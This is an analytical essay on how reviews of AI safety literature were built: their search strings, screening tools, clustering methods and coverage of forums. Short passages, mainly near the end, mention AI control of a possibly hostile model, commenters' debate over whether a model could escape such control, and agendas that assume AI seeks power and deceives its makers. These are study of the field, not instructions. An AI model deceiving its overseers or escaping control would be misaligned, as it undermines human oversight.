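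Omitting forums is more serious than an ordinary gap in coverage because it is connected with what the review set out to measure. People who worry about existential risk founded the Alignment Forum, and some of the best-known arguments for that worry are essays that no journal published. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes such grey literature. One example is Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), which argues for precaution from a few premises, including that highly capable AI is likely this century and that rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past. A review limited mainly to peer-reviewed work will miss such essays much more often than it misses papers on noisy data.

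Snowballing brought in some writing from outside journals and conferences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite preprints and a 2021 analysis of language models that Anthropic researchers published on their own website. But they do not say how many of the 117 snowballed papers passed screening, and even all 117 would be less than a third of the 383. Because the two followed references from influential papers, they would miss an essay that such papers rarely cite.

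The query also misses some peer-reviewed work on existential risk because its safety layer does not include "risk", "catastrophe", "extinction" or "control". For example, the title of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, one of McLean's sixteen articles, contains no form of "safe", "robust" or "align". The search would find it only if its abstract or keywords contained one of those terms.

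McLean's team had searched Scopus and Web of Science about three years earlier for names for AGI, and every article they kept is about AGI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accepted papers that mentioned any kind of machine learning together with one of three word stems, and most of their papers are about making current methods more reliable. Both results are unsurprising given the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review also covers some writing that McLean's excluded by rule, such as Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey.

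Peer review may favour concrete problems for another reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. Conferences that expect experiments will therefore publish more papers about present systems, even if many of the authors worry mainly about future ones.

### A paper's topic and its author's motive

The review's categories describe problems, and researchers can work on the same problem for different reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose two highly cited papers to represent research on noise and outliers. Hendrycks is the first author of both, and he now directs the Center for AI Safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the center's extinction statement as an example of the narrow framing. Both papers are older than the statement, and readers can't tell from their topic whether he wrote them with extinction in mind.

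People who care most about existential risk disagree about whether such research helps. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper disputes that existential safety work is disjoint from work on nearer problems. A commenter in *Progress in OODR will mostly be used to help roll out more* is more doubtful about research on out-of-distribution robustness (OODR), which is meant to keep systems reliable when inputs differ from the training data. The commenter argues that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so this research mostly leads to earlier releases and does little directly for humanity's long-term fate.

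This affects the second premise. The count suggests that most of the selected papers deal with concrete problems. It does not show that most of their authors are unconcerned about existential risk, or that they share the pluralist view of the field that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recommend.

### Every definition leaves someone out

Any reviewer of AI safety has to define the field, and every definition favours somebody. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions.

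| Definition | What belongs to AI safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conception | Research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI | Much work on legitimacy, justice and human flourishing |
| Catastrophic conception | Research on catastrophic harm from future systems | Bias, privacy, and technical work on harms from present systems |
| Engineering conception | Research that uses the methods of safety engineering | Theoretical arguments about power-seeking AI, proposals for governing AI |

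They prefer the first, which is also the broadest. They argue that it best explains what existing safety research has in common and that it would reduce harm the most. Their case does not depend on counting papers, so it avoids the problem of the search string.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a similarly broad field in *AI Safety for Everyone*, but their rules for selecting papers fit that aim poorly. They have no search term for bias, fairness or privacy, so papers on these harms got in only if the title, abstract or keywords also contained one of the three stems. They also require a need for safe AI algorithms, which favours engineers over people who study laws or institutions. Yet the honey paper got in, although its aim was accurate classification and it did not mention harm from AI.

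The argument may also be circular. Someone who defines AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe would say that most of the 383 papers were never about AI safety, and that the search query included them only because it was based on a broader definition. But the argument does not depend on the doubtful papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has the term in its title, comes from researchers whom everyone counts as part of the field, and deals with practical problems such as agents that explore unsafely. Many of the 383 papers tackle the same problems, which is enough to show that AI safety includes a large body of work on concrete risks.

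The review is not enough to show that existential risk is a marginal concern in the field. That would require knowing what share of all safety research deals with it, including research on forums and company websites. The review mostly makes a weaker claim, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh state that they do not mean to diminish the importance of existential risk. Kasirzadeh's phrase "very small fraction" is easier to misread because her article calls all 383 papers peer-reviewed and does not mention that the review left out forums. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the two researchers extended the data set with preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers because new safety research often bypasses peer review, but they still left out forum posts.

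### From a count to a recommendation

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recommend treating AI safety as part of technological safety in general, alongside aviation and nuclear power. They note that the four word clusters resemble the concerns of older fields. For example, research on constrained agents resembles control theory, and research on noisy data resembles reliability engineering. The resemblance is real, but it partly reflects the search query, since engineers in those fields also write about safe and robust systems. The number of papers on a problem depends on what researchers can test, fund and publish, as well as on how important the problem is.

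Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the review, but Kasirzadeh answers two general objections in her article. The first is that emphasizing extinction usefully attracts attention and money. She replies that this emphasis does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. The second is that present-day fixes may not work on a superintelligent system. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, as when early aircraft inspections developed into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. This reply is weaker than the first because aviation authorities could investigate a crash and change the rules for the next flight, whereas people who fear extinction from AI think the first serious failure could leave no chance to make such changes.

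## The AI Risk Repository, a review of existing risk lists

McLean's team reviewed individual papers, as did Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. Peter Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland, instead reviewed existing lists of AI risks. Companies, governments and academics had published dozens of these lists, often using the same name for different risks or several names for one risk. "Privacy", for example, could refer to a chatbot leaking personal details from its training data or a government watching its citizens.

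*The AI risk repository*, which appeared in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026, combines 74 of these documents in a public database of 1,725 entries. Each entry is a category or subcategory of risk, in the wording of the original document. The first version of the paper, from August 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents.

### Where the 74 documents came from

Slattery and colleagues registered a protocol in April 2024, and on 4 April they searched Scopus and seven preprint servers, including arXiv. A record had to contain a term for AI, a word for a list or survey ("framework", "taxonomy" or "review") and a word for danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard"). The search returned 13,171 records. The team then followed citations forwards and backwards from the documents they had accepted, and asked experts what was missing. These two steps added 4,192 records, some of them duplicates.

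| Step | Documents |
|---|---|
| Unique records | 17,288 |
| Records that somebody screened | 7,945 |
| Full texts assessed | 91 |
| Included by the first version | 43 |
| Added on later recommendations, May 2024 to December 2025 | 31 |
| Total | 74 |

The database search produced nearly half of the first 43 documents but fewer than a third of the final 74.

| Route | First 43 | Later 31 | All 74 |
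|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 0 | 21 (28%) |
| Following citations | 13 | 0 | 13 (18%) |
| Recommendations | 9 | 31 | 40 (54%) |

Some of the gaps in the search can be traced to its search terms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, is one of the best-known lists in the field, but it was included because an expert suggested it, not because the search found it. Slattery and colleagues name "overview" among their search terms, but the string they printed omits it. The title of *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contains "AGI" and "review" but refers to safety rather than risk, harm or hazard, and the paper entered the database only on a later recommendation.

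The team updates the database from recommendations, without repeating the search, so a list published since April 2024 gets in only if somebody suggests it, which can take a while. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the team didn't add a discussion paper that the British government wrote for its 2023 AI Safety Summit until the fourth version, in December 2025.

Recommendations also favour documents that people near the project know. Anyone can suggest a document through the public form, but the team also asks experts, including those who wrote lists already in the database. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* was added through a recommendation, and two of its authors, Risto Uuk and Slattery, also co-wrote the repository paper. The team rejected many suggestions, though, accepting 22 of the first 44 and only 9 of the next 78.

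The 74 documents are still much more varied than McLean's sixteen journal articles. They consist of 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 15 reports and 8 conference papers. McLean's rules would have excluded the last three groups, or two-thirds of the total. All the documents are in English, and none is a forum post. The most common affiliation is DeepMind, with six.

### Screening with ASReview

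The team screened the 13,171 database records with ASReview, a free program for active learning. In active learning, a person labels records as relevant or irrelevant while a model learns from the labels and chooses which record to show next. The models here were small classifiers trained on the screeners' own decisions, not chatbots. Two people worked independently, each with a separate copy of the project, and followed a procedure from Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*. It has four phases:

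1. Each screener labelled a random 1% of the records, about 132 each, to give the model something to learn from.
2. The program trained a simple model that estimates from the words in a record how likely it is to be relevant. The screener labelled the record with the highest estimate, the model updated its ranking, and the cycle repeated. If the model works, relevant records come early and then dry up.
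3. The program switched to a neural network that compares the meaning of sentences as well as individual words. It reordered the unread records, and the screeners continued until they had seen 50 irrelevant ones in a row.
4. The screeners went back over records they had rejected, starting with those the simple model thought most promising, to catch their own mistakes. They stopped after another 50 without a find.

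In the second phase, screeners are supposed to stop only when all four of these conditions hold:

- They have found all the key papers, a few documents that they know in advance belong in the review.
- They have screened at least twice as many records as they estimate to be relevant, judging by the random sample.
- They have screened more than 10% of all records.
- The last 50 records were all irrelevant.

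Slattery and colleagues chose four key papers, including McLean's review. They found three, but the simple model had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down. The team attributed this to a bug and started the third phase without meeting the first condition. They then found the paper within the first two records ranked by the neural network. Boetje and van de Schoot had included the change of model for such cases because a simple model can miss a relevant abstract with unusual wording.

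When screening ended, 9,343 records remained unread. One team member screened every record from citations and experts, so the unread ones must have come from the database search. About 71% of that search's results therefore went unread because a model had ranked them low.

### What the stopping rule can miss

A run of 50 irrelevant records proves little by itself because relevant records were so rare. Suppose 20 relevant documents remained among the 9,343 unread records, enough to nearly double the 21 that the search found. A random sample of 50 unread records would still have about a 90% chance of including none of them. The run in ASReview is better evidence than a random sample because the program shows the most promising records first. But this advantage depends on an accurate ranking, and the first model had misplaced one key paper in four.

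Slattery and colleagues write that the four conditions are meant to find 95% of relevant records, but they did not measure whether they reached that target. Boetje and van de Schoot aim only for a reasonable percentage, offer figures such as 50 records only as examples, and acknowledge that they have not compared their rule with others. *To include or not to include?* (Verdonschot, Dilles and colleagues, 2026) later examined how this rule performs on large, mixed sets of records.

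In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) objected that reviewers who stop screening early do not know what share of the relevant documents they have seen. In a 2024 commentary, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, they and ten co-authors concede that no method entirely removes the risk of missing relevant documents. Even reading every abstract would not remove it, since human screeners also miss relevant records.

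Missing a few documents probably does little harm to a catalogue of risks, because most of what they list will appear elsewhere. A map of disagreement is more vulnerable to such omissions because the model ranks records by their similarity to those the screeners have already accepted. A dissenting paper that uses different words is therefore likely to rank near the bottom, among the records that nobody reads.

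### Two ways of sorting the risks

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, reviewers choose the existing scheme that best suits their purpose and try to code their material with it. They look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, revise the scheme to include them, and repeat this until the scheme is stable. This is faster than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the initial scheme affects how reviewers interpret everything that follows.

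The AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies because some lists describe how risks arise and others describe the harm. The causal taxonomy started from a 2016 scheme by Yampolskiy, which classifies dangerous AI by when and how it became dangerous. After three rounds of changes, the taxonomy had three questions, each with two main answers and a third for unclear or mixed cases.

| Question | Main answers | Unclear or mixed |
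|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, humans 38% | 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Yes 35%, no 35% | 30% |
| When does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before 13% | 25% |

The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 list of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind. That list had six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. Many entries about AI failing or pursuing goals of its own did not fit any of them, so Slattery and colleagues added a seventh domain. The final version has 24 subdomains.

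| Domain | Documents that mention it | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% |

The domain added late became the largest, partly because it is broad. It includes AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes, software that performs badly, and models that nobody can explain. A team that had started from a list of catastrophic risks might have divided this domain more finely and combined discrimination and privacy into one.

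The coders placed 1,480 entries (86%) in the causal taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) in the domain taxonomy. Most of the rest were too vague or were not risks. One entry, for example, read only "Governance - Regulation". Two of the 74 documents contained no usable list.

### How far the coders agreed

Before screening, the two screeners labelled the same 23 records and agreed on 21 of them, or 91%. Slattery and colleagues do not report kappa, and with so few relevant records the percentage could mean very little. If each screener had accepted only one record, and a different one, agreement would also have been 91% but kappa would have been slightly below zero. At the full-text stage, one person read every document and a second checked 10%, about nine documents, and agreed on all of them.

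A single person coded each entry and discussed difficult cases with the team, so there is no measure of agreement between coders for either taxonomy. One author, Alexander Saeri, applied the domain taxonomy to all 777 entries of the first version. Slattery and colleagues list single coding as a limitation and say that double coding would have reduced the risk of error and bias. Their percentages for domains and causes therefore depend on judgements that no second coder has systematically checked.

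### Mentioning a risk and believing in it

Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI, so an author who considers a danger almost certain and one who includes it for completeness can produce identical entries. The team say they could not record how likely or severe the risks are. An expert who reviewed the causal taxonomy suggested recording both, but they left this to future work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which now runs the repository, has since published experts' views on which risks would do the most severe harm, but separately from the database.

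Some of the source documents did contain this kind of information. Only 12 of the 74 define risk, but 8 of those definitions include probability or likelihood. Weidinger and colleagues marked 10 of their 20 risks as observed and the other 10 as anticipated. Neither of the repository's taxonomies includes that distinction.

The percentages therefore measure how many documents mention a risk. AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes appears in 49% of the documents and unfair discrimination in 63%, but this does not show that half of the authors expect AI to turn against people, or that more of them worry about discrimination. Many of the documents are meant as checklists for companies or regulators, and there is good reason to include a merely conceivable danger in a checklist. The database also has no way to record that someone thinks a danger is imaginary.

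A low percentage is just as ambiguous. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could be mistreated, appears in two of the documents (3%), and risks from several AI systems interacting appear in five (7%). Authors who left these risks out may have rejected them, never thought of them, or considered them off topic. At least 23 of the documents deal only with language models or generative AI, so their authors may have seen no reason to discuss either subject.

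All five documents on multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025 and were added through later recommendations, so none of the first 43 documents counts toward the 7%. The team describes building a domain taxonomy with 23 subdomains, and multi-agent risks became the 24th. If the team did not recheck the earlier documents after adding it, 7% may be too low.

Slattery and colleagues use the low figures to suggest that future lists should cover AI welfare and multi-agent risks. This is reasonable advice for anyone writing a checklist. But if authors follow it, the percentages will rise whether or not anyone has changed their mind about either risk.

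The relative prominence of risks also depends on whether one counts entries or documents. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of entries and competition between AI developers 1%, but competition appears in 21% of documents and multi-agent risks in 7%. Neither count measures independent opinions, because some of the 74 documents overlap. Three are successive taxonomies by Weidinger's group, and two are versions 0.5 and 1.0 of the same safety benchmark. Another 27, including McLean's, describe themselves as reviews or surveys of earlier literature, so a risk can enter the database once from its original source and again from a review of that source.

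The causal taxonomy comes closest to recording disagreement. The coders classified 35% of the entries on concentration of power as intended and 33% as unintended. Slattery and colleagues suggest that such risks may be more contested than others, or just more complex. Complexity seems at least as likely an explanation, because one author can believe that some companies seek power while others acquire it by accident.

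### The rule against documents on a single risk

Slattery and colleagues added two exclusion rules after registering their protocol, and they disclosed the change. One rule excluded documents that focus on a single category of risk, and the other excluded documents about sources of risk or methods of risk assessment. They explain that they wanted only the most relevant documents, by which they meant broad classifications. The rules suit that purpose, since a paper on ten kinds of unfair decision would not help anyone compare discrimination with cyberattacks.

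But authors who argue about whether a risk is real usually do so in papers devoted to that risk. Slattery and colleagues cite one such paper, the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, as a reason to pay the subject more attention, but it could not count towards the 3% under their own rule. The rule excludes papers by both believers and sceptics, so it does not obviously favour either side, but it leaves out most of the argument about whether a risk is real.

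An older rule adds to the problem by excluding documents that discuss existing lists without proposing a new one. The team wanted to take each risk from its original source, but the rule would also have excluded a critic's paper that went through a published list and rejected half of it.

The team also seems to have applied the single-risk rule loosely. The database includes *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which covers only one of the 24 subdomains, and a 2023 paper on harm to animals from AI. The multi-agent report is one of the five documents behind the 7%, so excluding it would have left four.

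### A shared vocabulary

The repository is more useful for giving risks common names than for counting opinions. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, lets users sort its cases by both taxonomies, using labels that a program assigns. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that researchers have also applied the risk taxonomies to more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that displays the risks, incidents and governance documents for a subdomain side by side. A user can see, for instance, whether a frequently listed risk has led to many reported incidents or many rules.

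Common names for risks would also help a review of disagreement. Coders have to specify a risk before they can record whether a paper endorses or contests it, and the 24 subdomains give them a starting list. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same categories, so a review team would need to check this first.

They would also have to add existential risk, the subject of the main dispute, because none of the 24 subdomains is reserved for it. A document predicting that a misaligned AI will kill everyone falls into the same subdomain as one predicting that an AI will ignore its designers' wishes in some minor way, and the database has no field for severity.

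## A data set of forum posts and preprints

The reviews described so far left out the forums. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) focused on them in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They wanted to help newcomers find their way around alignment research, where people exchange ideas quickly and in many places. They downloaded whole forums, added preprints, blogs and transcripts, and used software to sort part of the collection by topic. They gathered the posts in March 2022, so their map shows the field as it was before ChatGPT was released.

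### What they collected and what they analysed

| Source | Items | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | Analysed |
| Alignment papers on arXiv | 707 | Analysed |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | Collected only |
| Wiki entries | 582 | Collected only |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 | Collected only |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 | Collected only |
| Reports and papers outside arXiv | 372 | Collected only |
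| Books | 23 | Collected only |
| LessWrong posts | about 28,250 | Baseline |
| Other AI papers that the alignment papers cite | 1,679 | Baseline |
| Papers on quantum physics | 1,000 | Baseline |

The team put LessWrong posts in the baseline, the writing it collected for comparison with alignment research, and none of the reported results seems to use them. This is a drawback because the Alignment Forum restricts who may post, so an outsider who objects to the field's assumptions will usually do so on LessWrong. In effect, the people who run the Alignment Forum did part of the screening.

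Kirchner and colleagues analysed only the Alignment Forum and arXiv, which together supplied 47% of the alignment items. They acknowledge that this might exclude some lines of research but consider a strong bias unlikely, because people cross-post or announce many blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum.

### From text to five clusters

The analysis had four steps.

1. The team joined the title and abstract of each article. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.
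2. A language model called SPECTER turned each text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Its developers trained it on scientific papers and their citations, so that related papers get similar vectors.
3. A program called UMAP projected the vectors onto two dimensions while trying to keep similar articles close together. The team could then draw every article as a dot on a map.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorted the articles into five clusters. Kirchner and colleagues write that they applied it to the SPECTER vectors, so the map displays the clusters but did not produce them.

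In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The program places k centres among the vectors, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = sum, over all articles, of (distance from the article to the centre of its cluster)²

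The smallest possible total falls as k rises and reaches zero when every article has its own cluster, so the total alone cannot determine k. The team followed the usual practice of plotting the total against k and looking for a bend after which extra clusters reduce the total only slightly. On a smooth curve, one analyst may see the bend at four and another at seven. Kirchner and colleagues concede that the number of clusters has "a subjective component", although elsewhere they call their decomposition unbiased.

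They named the clusters after checking who had written most in each, and then compared the names with the most frequent words.

| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Concepts and formal theory | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
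| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Sergey Levine (55) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |

The clusters add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the corpus table lists for the two analysed sources. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

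People who reuse the map can easily overlook the choices behind it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the five clusters to outline alignment research and says the team "discover" them. It also lists the same work on adversarial training under both agent and tool alignment. K-means could not have produced this overlap, because it assigns each article to exactly one cluster.

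### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

Research in three of the clusters (foundations, value alignment and governance), which Kirchner and colleagues call theoretical, appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum. Applied research, on agents and tools, appeared mostly on arXiv. A reviewer who searched only one of these sources in 2022 would have seen a field that mainly trains and tests systems (on arXiv) or mainly debates concepts (on the forum).

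Some of the separation could come from style. SPECTER's developers trained it on scientific papers, and the opening paragraphs of a forum post may read quite differently from an abstract on the same topic. But a later count that did not use SPECTER also suggests that the topics differ. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety and only 27 of those, about 1%, as agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are. Alignment foundations, a somewhat broader category, made up 31% of Kirchner's articles. The two studies cover different years and define safety differently, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

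A review of disagreement that leaves out the forum misses much of the theoretical argument, on both sides, about whether advanced AI would escape control.

### The fall after 2019 that never happened

When Kirchner and colleagues plotted the articles in their data set by year, the number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected that the drop came from gaps in their data. Their list of arXiv papers started from a bibliography compiled in 2020. They had added later papers by hand, from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading, and had evidently missed many, so the drop is not good evidence that researchers were abandoning formal papers for the forum.

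To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from the 1,679 other papers that these cite. The classifier used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to give each paper a score between 0 and 1 based on its SPECTER vector. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest.

The classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen other paper. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1, so this classifier ranks one such pair in four the wrong way round. Kirchner and colleagues call this good performance. The test was hard because papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment themselves, but the classifier easily rejected quantum physics papers.

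They then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and accepted those above 0.75. This added 4,621 papers, over six times as many as they had started with. With these included, the number of arXiv papers no longer fell but grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

The correction was surely right about the fall. The conference analysis used complete lists of accepted papers, so it had no seed list to go out of date. It counted 9 safety papers in 2019, 26 in 2020, 31 in 2021 and 48 in 2022.

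The corrected curve is less reliable as a measure of growth, because an AUC does not show what share of the accepted papers concern alignment. If 1,000 of 50,000 papers concerned alignment, and the cut-off admitted 40% of these and 5% of the others, the classifier would accept 400 papers correctly and 2,450 by mistake. The mistakes would increase as arXiv grew, so the curve would rise even if the number of alignment papers did not. Kirchner and colleagues chose the cut-off by looking at the scores of forum posts and at individual papers, but they do not report what share of the 4,621 papers was relevant.

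The same step reduced forum posts from 75% to about 30% of the articles from the two sources. Any claim about how much alignment research appears on forums depends on decisions like this one, and also on counting a two-page post and a paper that took a year as one item each.

### Duplicates, prolific authors, votes and comments

Kirchner and colleagues take cross-posting as reassurance about their coverage, but it also creates duplicates. The copies may differ in title and length, which makes them harder to match than duplicate database records. The team call the Alignment Forum and arXiv "non-redundant" but do not describe a check for work that appeared on both.

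Most researchers in the data had published fewer than five articles, but six had published more than 60. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations together have 444 authorships, equal to 45% of the articles in that cluster. In tool alignment, the top five have 75, or 13%. Joint articles count once for each author, so the true shares are a little lower. Even so, the size of the largest cluster depends heavily on how often a handful of people post. Stuart Armstrong alone has at least 239 articles across the clusters.

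Counting authors instead of posts would help, but forum authorship is hard to establish. The Alignment Forum did not let all users name co-authors until 2019. The fifth most prolific writer on foundations uses a pseudonym, "Diffractor", so a reviewer cannot look up the writer's employer or tell whether the same person also appears in the data under a real name.

Readers vote on forum posts, and the resulting score, called karma, is one way to separate influential posts from ignored ones. Kirchner's analysis does not use karma, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a hand-made survey of current research, draws on a reading of the 100 Alignment Forum posts that ranked highest for karma and novelty. Karma measures what the forum's own readers value. If they dislike an objection to the forum's shared beliefs, or find it badly informed, the post will have a low score and a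 reviewer who sorts by karma may never see it.

Comments are the greatest loss in Kirchner's corpus, which does not list them as a source. A corpus of posts alone leaves out, for example, two clearly opposed positions in the comments on the 2024 shallow review. The review notes a shift from alignment towards control, which means using a possibly hostile AI under safeguards that should catch it if it misbehaves. One commenter calls this "giving up", since people cannot contain a being that is smarter than they are and wants to be free. Another replies that control widens the safety margin, because it might catch a model that is only just capable of escaping and lets people use stronger models for alignment research in the meantime.

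### Clusters are topics

Even with the comments, the method would not have separated the two sides. Articles that defend or attack control use much the same words, so they get similar vectors. SPECTER may even place opposing articles closer together than word counts would, because its developers trained it to place papers near those they cite, and critics cite the work they criticize. Kirchner and colleagues warn that articles in the same cluster need not share a method or a research agenda.

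A reviewer studying disagreement can still use the clusters to sample documents, but has to read the documents to code them. Someone who plans to code 200 articles by hand could draw 40 from each cluster, so that governance is not underrepresented relative to foundations.

### Newer collections

Volunteers have continued Kirchner's data set as the Alignment Research Dataset. In the discussion of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a maintainer writes that the code needs work, that the public copy is out of date, and that collecting comments is still "a major todo".

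The 2026 post under discussion describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author, a former trader new to AI safety, asked Anthropic's Claude to find papers and existing lists, which produced about 350 papers. The author then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and had Claude read and summarise the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. The author acknowledges that this method favours the starting papers and under-represents blog posts and anything without an arXiv page. The three-citation rule would also exclude papers by critics who don't cite the field's usual references. Kirchner's team had downloaded the forums four years earlier, but the author could not find a good systematic way to add posts, though work on it had begun.

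The conference analysis deliberately excludes posts. It acknowledges that a large part of safety research appears as preprints, reports and blog posts, and presents its figures as a measure of how far AI safety has entered mainstream machine learning.

### The shallow reviews

People compile the most detailed maps that include forum posts, with some help from software. A group of forum members published the first, a list of active research agendas in AI alignment and safety, in November 2023. Three of the 2024 edition's five authors sign with forum names (technicalities, Stag and jordine). The most recent edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, appeared in December 2025. The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry, up from one hour in 2024.

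The rules for inclusion were loose at first. The 2024 team wrote that "the inclusion criterion is vibes: whether it seems relevant to us". The search for the 2025 edition was much wider and more explicit. The team gathered:

- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 safety researchers
- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts under the heading "AI"
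- links from four people's reading lists, a year of Twitter, and conference pages

The team used a language model to filter about 3,300 candidate links and suggest categories. The model made systematic omissions, so the team went through the filtered links by hand and added many more. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Arb Research published the data and code. The post gives the final total as about 800 links in one place and about 700 in another, and the number of candidates also varies. A PRISMA flow diagram would have required the team to reconcile these counts.

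The total had been about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research attributes the increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search, and estimates that the field grows by only about 20% a year. Using the number of links to measure growth would therefore overstate it, the opposite of the false decline in Kirchner's data.

The reviewers also tried automatic clustering and found that it "wasn't very good". They sorted the material by hand into about 70 research agendas, meaning bodies of work with similar methods, aims or leading figures. A paper can belong to several agendas. Agendas suit a map of disagreement better than topics do, because many entries include a theory of change, a short account of why the work is supposed to make AI safer. Small schools of thought also get their own entries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 publications on control in one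 year, whereas the conference analysis found 9 in eight years. Part of that gap may be due to labelling, since the conference analysis put each paper in only one category.

The 2024 team admit that using agendas as the unit excludes exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". All the editions cover technical work and omit most policy research. People who compile such lists also know some areas far better than others. The Berkeley researcher who wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a similar one-person effort, says it is probably biased towards the areas he or she knows best.

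### Classifying agendas by their assumptions

The reviewers also record how difficult each agenda's supporters expect alignment to be. They call the target case optimistic if the work relies on favourable assumptions, such as that a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning. In the worst case, AI systems seek power and deceive their makers from the start. This is closer to a record of positions than anything in Kirchner's data.

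But the labels are the reviewers' best guesses. For "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of a model's behaviour during or after training, the 2024 edition marks the theory of change as "imputed" and lists several assumptions, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Many engineers at AI companies do this work, and some of them may reject those assumptions or may never have considered them.

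Researchers can object in the comments to how the review classifies their work. In a comment on the 2024 edition, one researcher wrote that his or her agenda should have been marked as pessimistic, not worst-case, and that it did not address one of the problems the reviewers had assigned to it. The reviewers made the changes. Few journal reviews let researchers check how their work was classified, although this check works only for those who read the forum and care enough to comment.

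The reviewers match agendas to 13 problems taken from a 2023 post by a researcher known as davidad. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), says these problems belong to "one particular view of the field", which it calls orthodox. It matches 29 agendas to the problem that goals may generalise badly to new situations, and 26 to the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a confused idea can appear in this scheme only as a critic.

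### What the shallow reviews record about critics

Entries have a line for critiques, which the databases and reviews described so far lack. Most of the critiques are links labelled only with a title or a surname, so the reader has to open each one to learn the objection. For many agendas in the 2024 edition, the line reads "not found".

For the 2025 edition, Arb Research looked for critiques using links between LessWrong posts, Google Scholar citations, a web-link search tool and manual searches. The team report that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" and that their coverage is probably "severely lacking". They mostly left out critiques on social networks. An agenda with no listed critiques may therefore be uncontroversial, too small to have attracted critics, or criticized somewhere the search didn't cover.

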